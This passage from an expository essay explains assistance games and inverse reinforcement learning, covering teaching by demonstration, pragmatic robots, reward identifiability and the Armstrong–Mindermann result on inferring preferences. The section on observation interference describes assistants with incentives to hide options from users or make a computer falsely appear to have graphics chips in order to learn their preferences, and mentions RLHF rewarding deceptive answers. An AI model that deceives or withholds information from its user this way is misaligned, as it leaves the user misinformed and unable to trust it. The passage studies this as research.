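A person who ignored the robot would instead make two staples whenever θ was below ½ and two paperclips whenever it was above, because two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her and one of each is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*, and standard IRL assumes it. A robot that expected it would respond to two staples by making 90 more staples.

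But suppose her θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples only slightly better:

| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making staples yields 92(1 − θ) in total and making one of each yields 51, so the two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Her optimal choice is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at θ = ½.

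Averaged over all θ, teaching adds just 0.27 points or so to a total of 69, because it helps only people who are nearly indifferent. The example matters more for what it implies about IRL. A robot that assumes expert demonstrations would see one of each and conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, when it could be anything from 0.446 to 0.554. That does no harm in this game, because 50 of each is the robot's best choice throughout that range. But in a job where 0.46 and 0.54 called for different actions, the robot could confidently choose the wrong one.

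### Teaching a robot to navigate

The simulated navigation task, in which a person steers a robot around a grid before it continues alone, gave a larger test of teaching. The reward on each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known spot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of weights at random and compared two simulated people on each. One maximised her own reward while steering. The other chose the path τ with the highest value of

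φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the average total the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. The first term is the path's reward, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. The number η sets how much teaching counts.

In the paper's illustrated example, the expert drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The instructive path visited both high-reward areas, and from it the robot inferred a much better map of the rewards. Across the 500 sets of weights, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to inferred rewards closer to the true ones, with both 3 and 10 features.

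The robot in this experiment used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which interprets demonstrations as ordinary attempts at the task, so a good teacher can help even a robot that isn't designed to account for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach in a similar way, but the experiment used a simulated teacher, so it could not test this.

### Learning while acting

An obvious alternative is to learn the reward first and maximise it afterwards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a "very naive sketch" that people once considered: run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward. The assistance game was partly a response to the problems with that plan.

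Suppose a robot has to stain a wooden table. It assigns a 60% probability to the owner wanting a dark finish and 40% to her wanting a light one. The right finish is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. The owner is out until evening. The robot could phone her, losing 1 point for the interruption, or leave the table bare until she returns, losing 2 for the delay. It could also darken a light finish later, losing 1 point, but it can't lighten a dark one.

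| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stain it dark now | 6 |
| Stain it light now and leave it | 4 |
| Wait until evening and ask | 8 |
| Phone her now | 9 |
| Stain it light now, and darken it this evening if she wants | 9.4 |

A robot that had finished learning would stain the table dark, because that has the higher average score. The best plan instead begins with the finish she probably doesn't want, because the robot can change that finish later. If the robot were 95% sure she wanted a dark table, staining it dark at once would be worth 9.5 points, more than any other plan, so the same calculation also keeps the robot from asking pointless questions.

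In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues made the general argument that an assistant can take account of what each action will let it learn, because it uses one policy for both inference and action, whereas reward learning puts them in separate stages. Some evidence suggests that such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. In a 2020 experiment by Mark Woodward and colleagues, neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information, share it and answer questions, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024).

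The separation causes a problem when a robot learns from the state of a room. A robot that inferred a reward from a tidy house and then simply maximised it would tend to leave everything where it was, because it inferred the reward by assuming that people had already arranged the house to suit themselves. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". He instead treats what the robot infers from the house as a prior, which it revises as it interacts with the person.

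Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make a related case against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their output. This method can give the assistant an incentive to deceive, because people may rate an answer that only looks good as highly as one that is good. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is the person's actual reward, so a favourable rating given by mistake doesn't increase it. Designers can write such a payoff into a mathematical model but can't measure it in a real person.

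Asking is most valuable when mistakes are permanent. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning depend on the machine being able to recover from any error, which lets it learn by trying everything. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) drop that assumption and let the machine ask for help. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors also earns a high reward, in the sense that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Caution therefore need not reduce average reward much in the long run, provided that help is available.

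### Settling the goal in one move

How much a machine learns from an action depends on whether it expects the person to be teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies this with a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. They have stacked two, and each will add one more. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a squat shape, which needs both at the side. Suppose the robot gives the squat shape a prior probability of 20%.

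A *literal* robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the squat shape must put her block at the side. Someone who wants the L could start with either block, so she puts it at the side half the time. If the person puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(squat | side) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓

The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it adds a block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L and adds the side block, so she gets an L whatever she does. This happens whenever the prior for the squat shape is below ⅓. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because she already makes no mistakes in this calculation.

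Now suppose she knows how the literal robot reasons, and that it sometimes makes mistakes. If she wants an L, either move will probably get her one, but placing her block on top is slightly better because it leaves the robot surer of what to do. If she wants the squat shape, she has a chance of getting it only if she places her block at the side. So a person who thinks ahead puts her block on top for an L and at the side for the squat shape. A *pragmatic* robot expects this, so it can tell from a single block which shape she wants.

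Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game optimally under two conditions. No two goals can share a best opening move, and making those moves must not require the person to give up any reward. The computation then takes about as long as planning with a known goal. Paperclips and staples fails both conditions, since three opening moves can't distinguish infinitely many values of θ, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up some reward to signal her goal.

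The result also relies on people being reliable. If she chooses between her moves with β = 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the squat shape from 20% to about 71%. At β = 1 it reaches only about 31%, and the robot builds an L anyway. (Both figures assume that she pictures a literal robot with a β of 1.)

Some researchers doubt that pragmatic robots are a good idea, because they depend on the person really intending to teach. The block example shows what is at stake. If neither player ever slips, they build the right shape this often:

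| | She acts as if alone | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with someone who isn't teaching because half of the people who want an L put their first block at the side, which the robot interprets as a request for the squat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not its model is accurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. They call it *corrigible*, meaning that a person can always steer it to either shape. This helps someone who has learned how the robot interprets her, but a newcomer might be better off with the literal robot. Their tests used simulated players, so they do not show which kind of person is more common.

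### Agreeing on what actions mean

Teaching works only if both sides attach the same meaning to an action. The theorems about optimal pairs leave this problem out because they assume that the two coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow her half of such a plan. In the block example, a convention emerges because both players start from the same idea of what a solitary builder would do. Other games have several equally good conventions and no reason to choose one over another.

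*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a person and an assistant could learn a convention by playing repeatedly. In each round, the person sees her preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. The paper compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

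Even finding that pair is hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found algorithms that run in reasonable time and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's reward, minus a shortfall that matters less and less as play continues. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

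For this to work, the person needs to change her policy rarely, so that her actions keep their meaning long enough for the assistant to learn it, and the assistant needs to adapt quickly when she does change it. But convergence is slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the two share a codebook from the start.

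The result has two weaknesses as a guide to real assistants. It requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and it requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round, which is much more information than an assistant usually has.

The game also assumes that the person already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. Its simulated people choose repeatedly among options, like gamblers at a row of slot machines, and learn by trial which gives the most reward. The assistant sees their choices but not their rewards. With a correct model of how people learn, it reduced the regret of most kinds of learner. When it assumed that they already knew the best option and only made random errors, the results could be worse than with no assistant. A diner's first order at a new restaurant is weak evidence of her favourite dish, and a machine that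 treats it as strong evidence may keep her from trying anything else.

### When the machine hides things from the person

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues study what happens when each sees only part of it. They say an assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed when another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. One might expect an assistant that shares the person's goals never to do this.

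An assistant often has good reason to reveal more to the person. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she wouldn't. If the assistant switches logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to +0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, which also lets her see when it has failed. Emmons and colleagues prove that if an assistant sees nothing the person can't see, the two can do as well as possible without the assistant interfering with what she observes.

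An assistant can have a reason to hide information from a person when it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but can communicate only by hiding entries. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that she picks one that works. Hiding entries takes information away from her if she knows nothing about the assistant's policy, but if she knows the policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant doesn't interfere with her information, if interference is judged by taking the whole policy into account. The assistant also doesn't need to hide entries if it can send her a message. But this assumes that communicating takes no time or effort and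 that she understands the message, and a long explanation takes time to read.

More troublingly, the assistant can have an incentive to deceive her in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she must choose between two computers that have different brands of processor and no graphics chips. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor. The assistant will later have to choose for her between a machine with graphics chips and one without. It would learn only which brand she prefers if it showed her the true options, but it could learn whether she wants graphics chips by making one of the computers appear to have them. She could remove the incentive by telling the assistant her preference, but answering every such question would be tiresome if there were many decisions to make.

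People's mistakes give a machine another reason to hide information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell the person which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. With the summary, she chooses between 0 and an expected 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the manual makes her more likely to choose the worthless setting when the other is worth only 1. The difference is small and depends on the Boltzmann formula, so it is weak evidence about how real people would respond to a manual.

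Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that she could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five and so making the choice itself. When she was more reliable, hiding products conveyed what the assistant knew but also kept her from using what she knew, and the best number to hide depended on how much the assistant could see. If it had no private information, each product it hid made the result worse.

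Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, although with more uncertainty. Few users know their assistant's policy well enough to do this. Hiding information also benefits the user only if the assistant is right about what she wants and what will work. An assistant that was wrong about compatibility would hide the one version she needed, and she might never learn that it existed. They suggest that assistants show when they have withheld something and let the user override the decision.

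## Can behaviour reveal the reward if we know how people choose?

A machine can be wrong about what someone wants because it has seen too little of her behaviour or because it misunderstands how she chooses. But even if it knows the correct behavioural model, including β, and has watched her long enough to know exactly how often she takes each action in each situation, many different reward functions will still fit. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value, so reward functions are only partly identifiable from behaviour.

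In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what the most common kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward function. By their test, this ambiguity is harmless for a task if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result in that task.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

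Imagine a woman who can either make tea at home or walk to a café. Tea is worth 6 to her and coffee at the café is worth 10. The walk and leaving the café without a coffee are both worth 0. The coffee comes one step after the walk, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, setting out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she walks on about 95% of days.

*Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If tea were worth 12 and coffee 20, walking would still be best, and someone who never made mistakes would behave as before. A Boltzmann-rational person would make fewer mistakes, because the gap between her options would double. A machine that knows β can therefore work out the scale from how often she makes mistakes. If it doesn't know β, it can't distinguish a person with strong preferences from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. van der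 Laan and colleagues fix the equivalent of β at 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

*Potential shaping* moves reward earlier or later in time. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Whatever she gains on entering a state, she pays back on leaving it, so over a whole sequence of moves the additions cancel. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best.

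Suppose Φ is 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The walk now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, the coffee earns 10 − 10 = 0, and leaving without a coffee earns −10. These rewards describe a woman who loves arriving at cafés and gets nothing from coffee, but would hate to leave without drinking one. Although she sounds quite different from the first woman, she walks to the café, drinks coffee and stays at home exactly as often as the first woman does.

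When an action has several possible outcomes, *redistribution* raises the reward of some and lowers that of others, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

| Change to the reward | Always picks the best option | Boltzmann-rational, β known | Maximises entropy, β known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | Different behaviour |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
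| Redistribution | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Any other change that keeps the same best actions | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | Different behaviour |

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the last two columns, shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity. Perfect choosers leave much more ambiguity about the reward. If the woman always walked to the café, the machine would learn only that tea was worth less than 9. She would also never enter many states, and the machine could conclude little about those except that nothing in them was good enough to make her go there.

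Earlier analyses missed redistribution because they did not give each outcome a separate reward, which left nothing to redistribute. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and that later work let it depend only on the state and the action.

### When the ambiguity does harm

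The café also sells a sandwich, worth 1.5 to her, and a surprise lunch that is equally likely to be curry or soup. She usually orders the sandwich. The machine considers three hypotheses about what curry and soup are worth to her:

| Curry, soup | Surprise at 50–50 odds | How often she orders it | Surprise at 90–10 odds | How often she would order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1.0 | 38% | 1.8 | 57% |
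| 0, 2 | 1.0 | 38% | 0.2 | 21% |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 38% | 1.0 | 38% |

At even odds, the sandwich is the best choice under all three hypotheses, and all three predict the same mistakes. A machine that orders for her can use any of them without loss to her. Then the café changes its recipe, and 90% of surprise lunches are curry. The surprise is now the best choice under the first hypothesis, but the sandwich is still best under the other two. If the machine had used the first hypothesis and the second was true, it would order her a lunch worth 0.2 instead of one worth 1.5.

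The error could be much larger. If curry is worth x, soup must be worth 2 − x to keep the average at 1. At 90–10 odds the surprise is then worth 0.8x + 0.2, which can be any number because x can. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one, then for any expected reward you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

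The theorem covers even tiny changes in the odds, but a tiny change matters only if the person's tastes are extreme. If the odds moved only to 51–49, the surprise would beat the sandwich only if curry were worth more than 26 and soup less than −24. A prior that treats such values as implausible therefore gives substantial protection against small changes, but little against a change to 90–10.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that, as long as the odds stay the same, the machine can use log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often an entropy-maximising person takes each action, as a stand-in for her reward. For the lunches, this gives about −0.47 for the sandwich and −0.97 for the surprise. The gap of 0.5 is correct, but neither number measures how much she likes that lunch. With this stand-in, the machine can correctly compare any two policies under the same odds and discount factor, and it can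 predict what she would order if the café dropped something from the menu. It generally can't predict how well a policy would do if the recipe changed.

Shaping can also do harm when conditions change. Suppose the café starts closing without notice on half of all days. For the woman who likes coffee, setting out is now worth 0.9 × ½ × 10, or 4.5, so she should stay at home and have tea. Whether a machine that has learned the shaped reward recommends tea depends on where it attached the 9 points. If it attached them to arriving at an open café, it expects to collect them half the time, so it values setting out at 4.5 and recommends tea. If it attached them to setting out, it still values the walk at 9 and sends her to the café. Rawat and Rust describe rewards of this second kind, which depend on the state and the action, and show that two of them can match in one environment and diverge in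 another.

Changing the discount factor causes problems either way. With γ = 0.5, the walk is worth 5 under the true reward, which is less than tea. It is still worth 9 under the shaped reward, because those 9 points were calculated with the old discount factor.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources of evidence are good enough to compute the best policy in the environment where the machine learned. That is reassuring if the machine takes over a person's job under the same conditions. But an assistant's presence often changes the conditions. A robot that can fetch coffee gives its owner a choice she didn't have before, and her old walks to the café don't show whether she would want the robot to go.

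### How economists choose one answer

Economists faced the same problem when they estimated preferences from choices over time. A person's choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the values of her options. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to estimate but only 300 independent choice probabilities, one too few in every state.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 exactly what is missing. In Kang's restatement, two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same choice probabilities if and only if

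r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ. This is potential shaping again, averaged over the possible next states and with the sign of Φ reversed. It assumes that the economist already knows the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar also showed that choices alone can't separate the discount factor from the rewards, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes. A less patient woman with γ = 0.6 would behave like the first one if coffee were worth 15 to her and leaving without it were worth 5.

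The usual solution is to choose an *anchor action* in each state and declare its reward, often as zero. This supplies the missing number. Kang shows how the rest follows for an entropy-maximising person with β = 1. When the anchor's reward is zero, the value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s)

where the average is over the states that the anchor leads to. If she rarely takes the anchor, the state must offer her something much better.

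Suppose an economist knows that tea is worth 6 to her, and sets the reward for leaving the café without a coffee to zero. The economist can then recover her true reward from her choices. She leaves without a coffee on about one visit in 22,000, so the formula gives the café a value of 10, and the coffee must be worth 10. At home she chooses walking over tea by odds of about 20 to 1, which puts the value of walking 3 points above tea, at 9. The café's discounted value is also 9, so the walk itself is worth nothing.

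But if the economist had set the *coffee's* reward to zero instead, the same steps would give the café a value of about zero and the walk a reward of 9. This is the shaped reward from before, and it fits her behaviour just as well. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), point out that the economist cannot use data to refute such a choice of anchor without further assumptions.

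Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can describe. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions even when the model fits perfectly. I think both are describing the same fact, since in the café example the choice of anchor changes nothing until the café starts closing.

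*Nonparametric Identification in Index Models of Link Formation* (2017), a paper on how networks form, correctly distinguishes harmless normalisations from harmful ones. A normalisation is harmless if researchers treat it as a label for a set of models and report only the conclusions that hold for every model in the set. It becomes harmful when they report a number that would have been different under another label.

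In models of firms entering and leaving a market, behaviour can't separate the cost of entering, the cost of staying and the money recovered on leaving, so economists usually set one of the three to zero. Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki studied in 2014 how this assumption affects predictions about new policies. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the resulting bias can even reverse the sign of a predicted effect. Competition makes prediction harder still, because each firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do, much as it depends on the odds in its environment, and a new policy changes the rivals' behaviour too. Economists therefore can't safely make some predictions about a market that they can make about a single decision-maker.

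Sometimes the setting suggests a believable anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, where the anchor was giving up on the story, because a reader who quits can reasonably be assumed to get nothing more from it. Extra assumptions can also identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord use cases where two situations offer the same immediate reward but different futures. For example, if the woman's coffee tastes the same whatever is on her loyalty card, but she visits more often when she is one stamp away from a free one, the difference shows how much she cares about the future.

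Machine learning researchers have tried to learn the missing part instead of assuming it. In *adversarial IRL*, one network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the machine's, while the machine learns to fool it. The network's score is the sum of a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), and researchers hope that only the reward describes what the expert wants. Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, but one that retrained on the reward from adversarial IRL found a new way to crawl.

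Kang shows that this split is guaranteed to be right only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic results, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The first condition is itself an assumption about people, because it rules out a woman who enjoys the walk as well as where it takes her.

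### Watching people in different conditions

The café's change of recipe created the problem with the surprise lunch, but it also gives the machine a way to solve it. The machine can wait to see how often she orders the surprise at the new odds, then check whether that rate is closest to 57%, 21% or 38%, the figures in the last column of the table.

Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments identifies a reward up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough. But Skalse and Abate note that this result is for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the reward depends on outcomes, two environments may be too few. With ten possible surprise lunches, the machine would need to see her choose under ten different sets of odds, because each set gives one equation and the value of each lunch relative to the sandwich is unknown.

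An observer who can choose the conditions learns more about the reward. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that someone free to set the odds needs only a few experiments to learn as much as theory allows. Watching people who plan over different horizons can also help, but only if they all want the same things. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 proof that this identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. In the café example, a less patient woman with γ = 0.5 would stay at home if she liked coffee and walk if she liked arriving.

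One well-chosen environment can reveal as much about a reward as several. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first. How much an environment reveals depends on which trade-offs its possible routes contain. If every route crosses the same number of grey squares, a person's choice of route can't show what a grey square is worth.

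All these methods assume that the person knows the odds. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. Suppose the woman loves curry but hasn't heard about the new recipe. She will keep ordering the surprise 38% of the time, so the second environment will make the machine confident, wrongly, that she likes curry and soup equally.

It might be simpler to ask her whether she would rather have curry or soup. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short pieces of behaviour, and make Boltzmann-style mistakes with a known β, their answers identify the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete sequences, their answers leave some shaping undetermined.

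As with the apples and pears, perfect choices would be less informative than slightly unreliable ones. If she always ranked curry above the sandwich and the sandwich above soup, the machine would learn the order of her preferences but not their strength, so it couldn't tell whether she would prefer the sandwich to an even chance of curry or soup. It could infer the strength from her mistakes, but this depends on their exact form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not carry the same information.

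Combining comparisons with demonstrations helps only when each provides information about the reward that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward when they all come from one environment. Experiments are also limited in practice, because the conditions that matter most may be ones that nobody thought to test or that would be too dangerous to put a person in.

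### Assuming that the reward is simple

Without new evidence, researchers can still rule out some rewards by making assumptions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study people whose wants change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse because there is a separate reward to find at every step. They try two assumptions: that the reward changes as few times as the behaviour allows, and that it combines a small number of features.

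For the first, they wrote an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. It extends a single fixed reward as far back as that reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, with 50 steps and five changes of reward, it recovered the timing perfectly when they gave it the exact policy. From observed behaviour it needed a great deal of data:

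| Demonstrations | Average number of changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the algorithm inferred a simpler explanation of the behaviour than the true one. No person will provide eight million demonstrations, so this version is more a test of the theory than a practical method.

For the second assumption, Shehab and colleagues learned a reward on an open grid and used it on two altered grids, one with walls and one with squares that were hard to leave. The resulting policies predicted the correct behaviour almost as well as policies computed from the true reward, and better than those from two earlier methods. This is encouraging because the conditions changed. But the true reward was a combination of two features, as the method assumed, and the method learned from the exact policy.

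Learning is much faster when designers know the features and only the weights are missing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. In this measure of error, a combination of weights counts more the more strongly it affects behaviour, and not at all if it has no effect. If the woman has drunk a coffee every time she walked to the café, and never otherwise, the error can shrink to zero without revealing which of the two she enjoys.

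## Can behaviour reveal the reward if we do not know how people choose?

The machine's conclusions about the café-goer all depended on knowing how she chooses. If it has to infer that too, it can't rule out any account of what she wants, even with complete knowledge of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

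Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, which maps a reward function to a policy and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy is then π = p(R). The machine observes only π and has to recover both p and R from it, which is a bit like being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name the first. To set aside the problem of limited data, they suppose that the machine already knows π perfectly, so observing her for longer would add no information.

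### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that maps every reward function to π. Watching the person in more environments, which helped with the surprise lunches, doesn't help here because a planner of this kind can produce the observed behaviour in each environment.

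If a machine knows nothing about R, any policy it follows could fall far short of the best one, so it has no safe choice. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for machines whose reward signal may be wrong, but the argument carries over. Let M be the value of the best policy under some reward R, m the value of the worst, and v the value of the policy the machine follows. The machine's regret is M − v. Under −R, every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth −m, the machine's is worth −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

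If R is the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, that gap, M − m, is the largest regret any policy could have. So whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward that the person's behaviour can't rule out. This is a worst-case result, and it treats −R as seriously as R. Most of us would dismiss −R at once, but only because we already know something about people.

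### Five explanations of a smoker

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose she also tells her friends that she wants to stop. Her policy covers what she says as well as what she does, and all these explanations fit it exactly:

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | What a machine serving that reward would do |
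|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | She smokes and says she wants to stop, whatever her reward | Nothing; everything is worth 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep her smoking and complaining about it |
| Anti-greedy planner | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Prevent everything she normally does |
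| Ordinary reading | She makes sensible plans but gives in to temptation | Health, more than cigarettes | Help her stop |
| Ordinary reading, reversed | She chooses as a person with the opposite wants would | The opposite: illness is good and health is bad | Make her ill |

If she protested that she didn't want to be ill, it would make no difference, because the planner in each row would predict the protest too.

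### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these explanations look contrived, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They prove that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations, which they call *degenerate*, are close to the simplest possible.

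Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million bits long, and a simple step such as applying a planner to a reward takes 100 bits. No explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. If one were, adding the 100-bit step that applies its planner to its reward would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. The indifferent explanation is about 1,000,100 bits long, because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy one is about the same length, because it consists of the policy and an instruction to award a point for following it. Reversing any explanation takes only two minus signs, so the ordinary reading and its reverse are also nearly the same length.

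The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which these steps are short. Someone could invent a language in which the ordinary reading is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is very long. There is no agreed test for which languages are reasonable.

An explanation can also be almost as short as the simplest one and still be much less probable. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation 200 bits longer than its rival would have almost no chance. Even two minus signs could make a large difference, although which reading needs them depends on the language the explanations are written in. If that language's basic search command finds the lowest number instead of the highest, the reversed reading may be the shorter one.

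The case against Occam's razor therefore needs a further claim, that the ordinary reading is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, with three reasons for believing it:

- The ordinary reading has to specify how large each of the person's mistakes is, and real mistakes are full of odd detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Under the indifferent and greedy explanations, nobody ever makes a mistake, so there is nothing to specify.
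- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even in one person before and after an argument. Choosing one set of judgements takes information that isn't in the policy.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time and haven't found one.

These are good reasons to think that the ordinary reading is complex, but the smoker's behaviour is complex too. If her brain contains something like wants and a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might represent them. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to run that program and repackage the result. Physicists rely on simplicity even though a similar trick could replace any of their theories with a law that lists everything that happens. But a machine that could predict everything the smoker will ever do would still have to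 decide whether to help her stop, and it is much less clear that the shortest program would have a part labelled "wants". The conjecture is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising slow programs still ranks the degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude them, but a combination that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest could still meet that requirement.

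### What the machine has to assume

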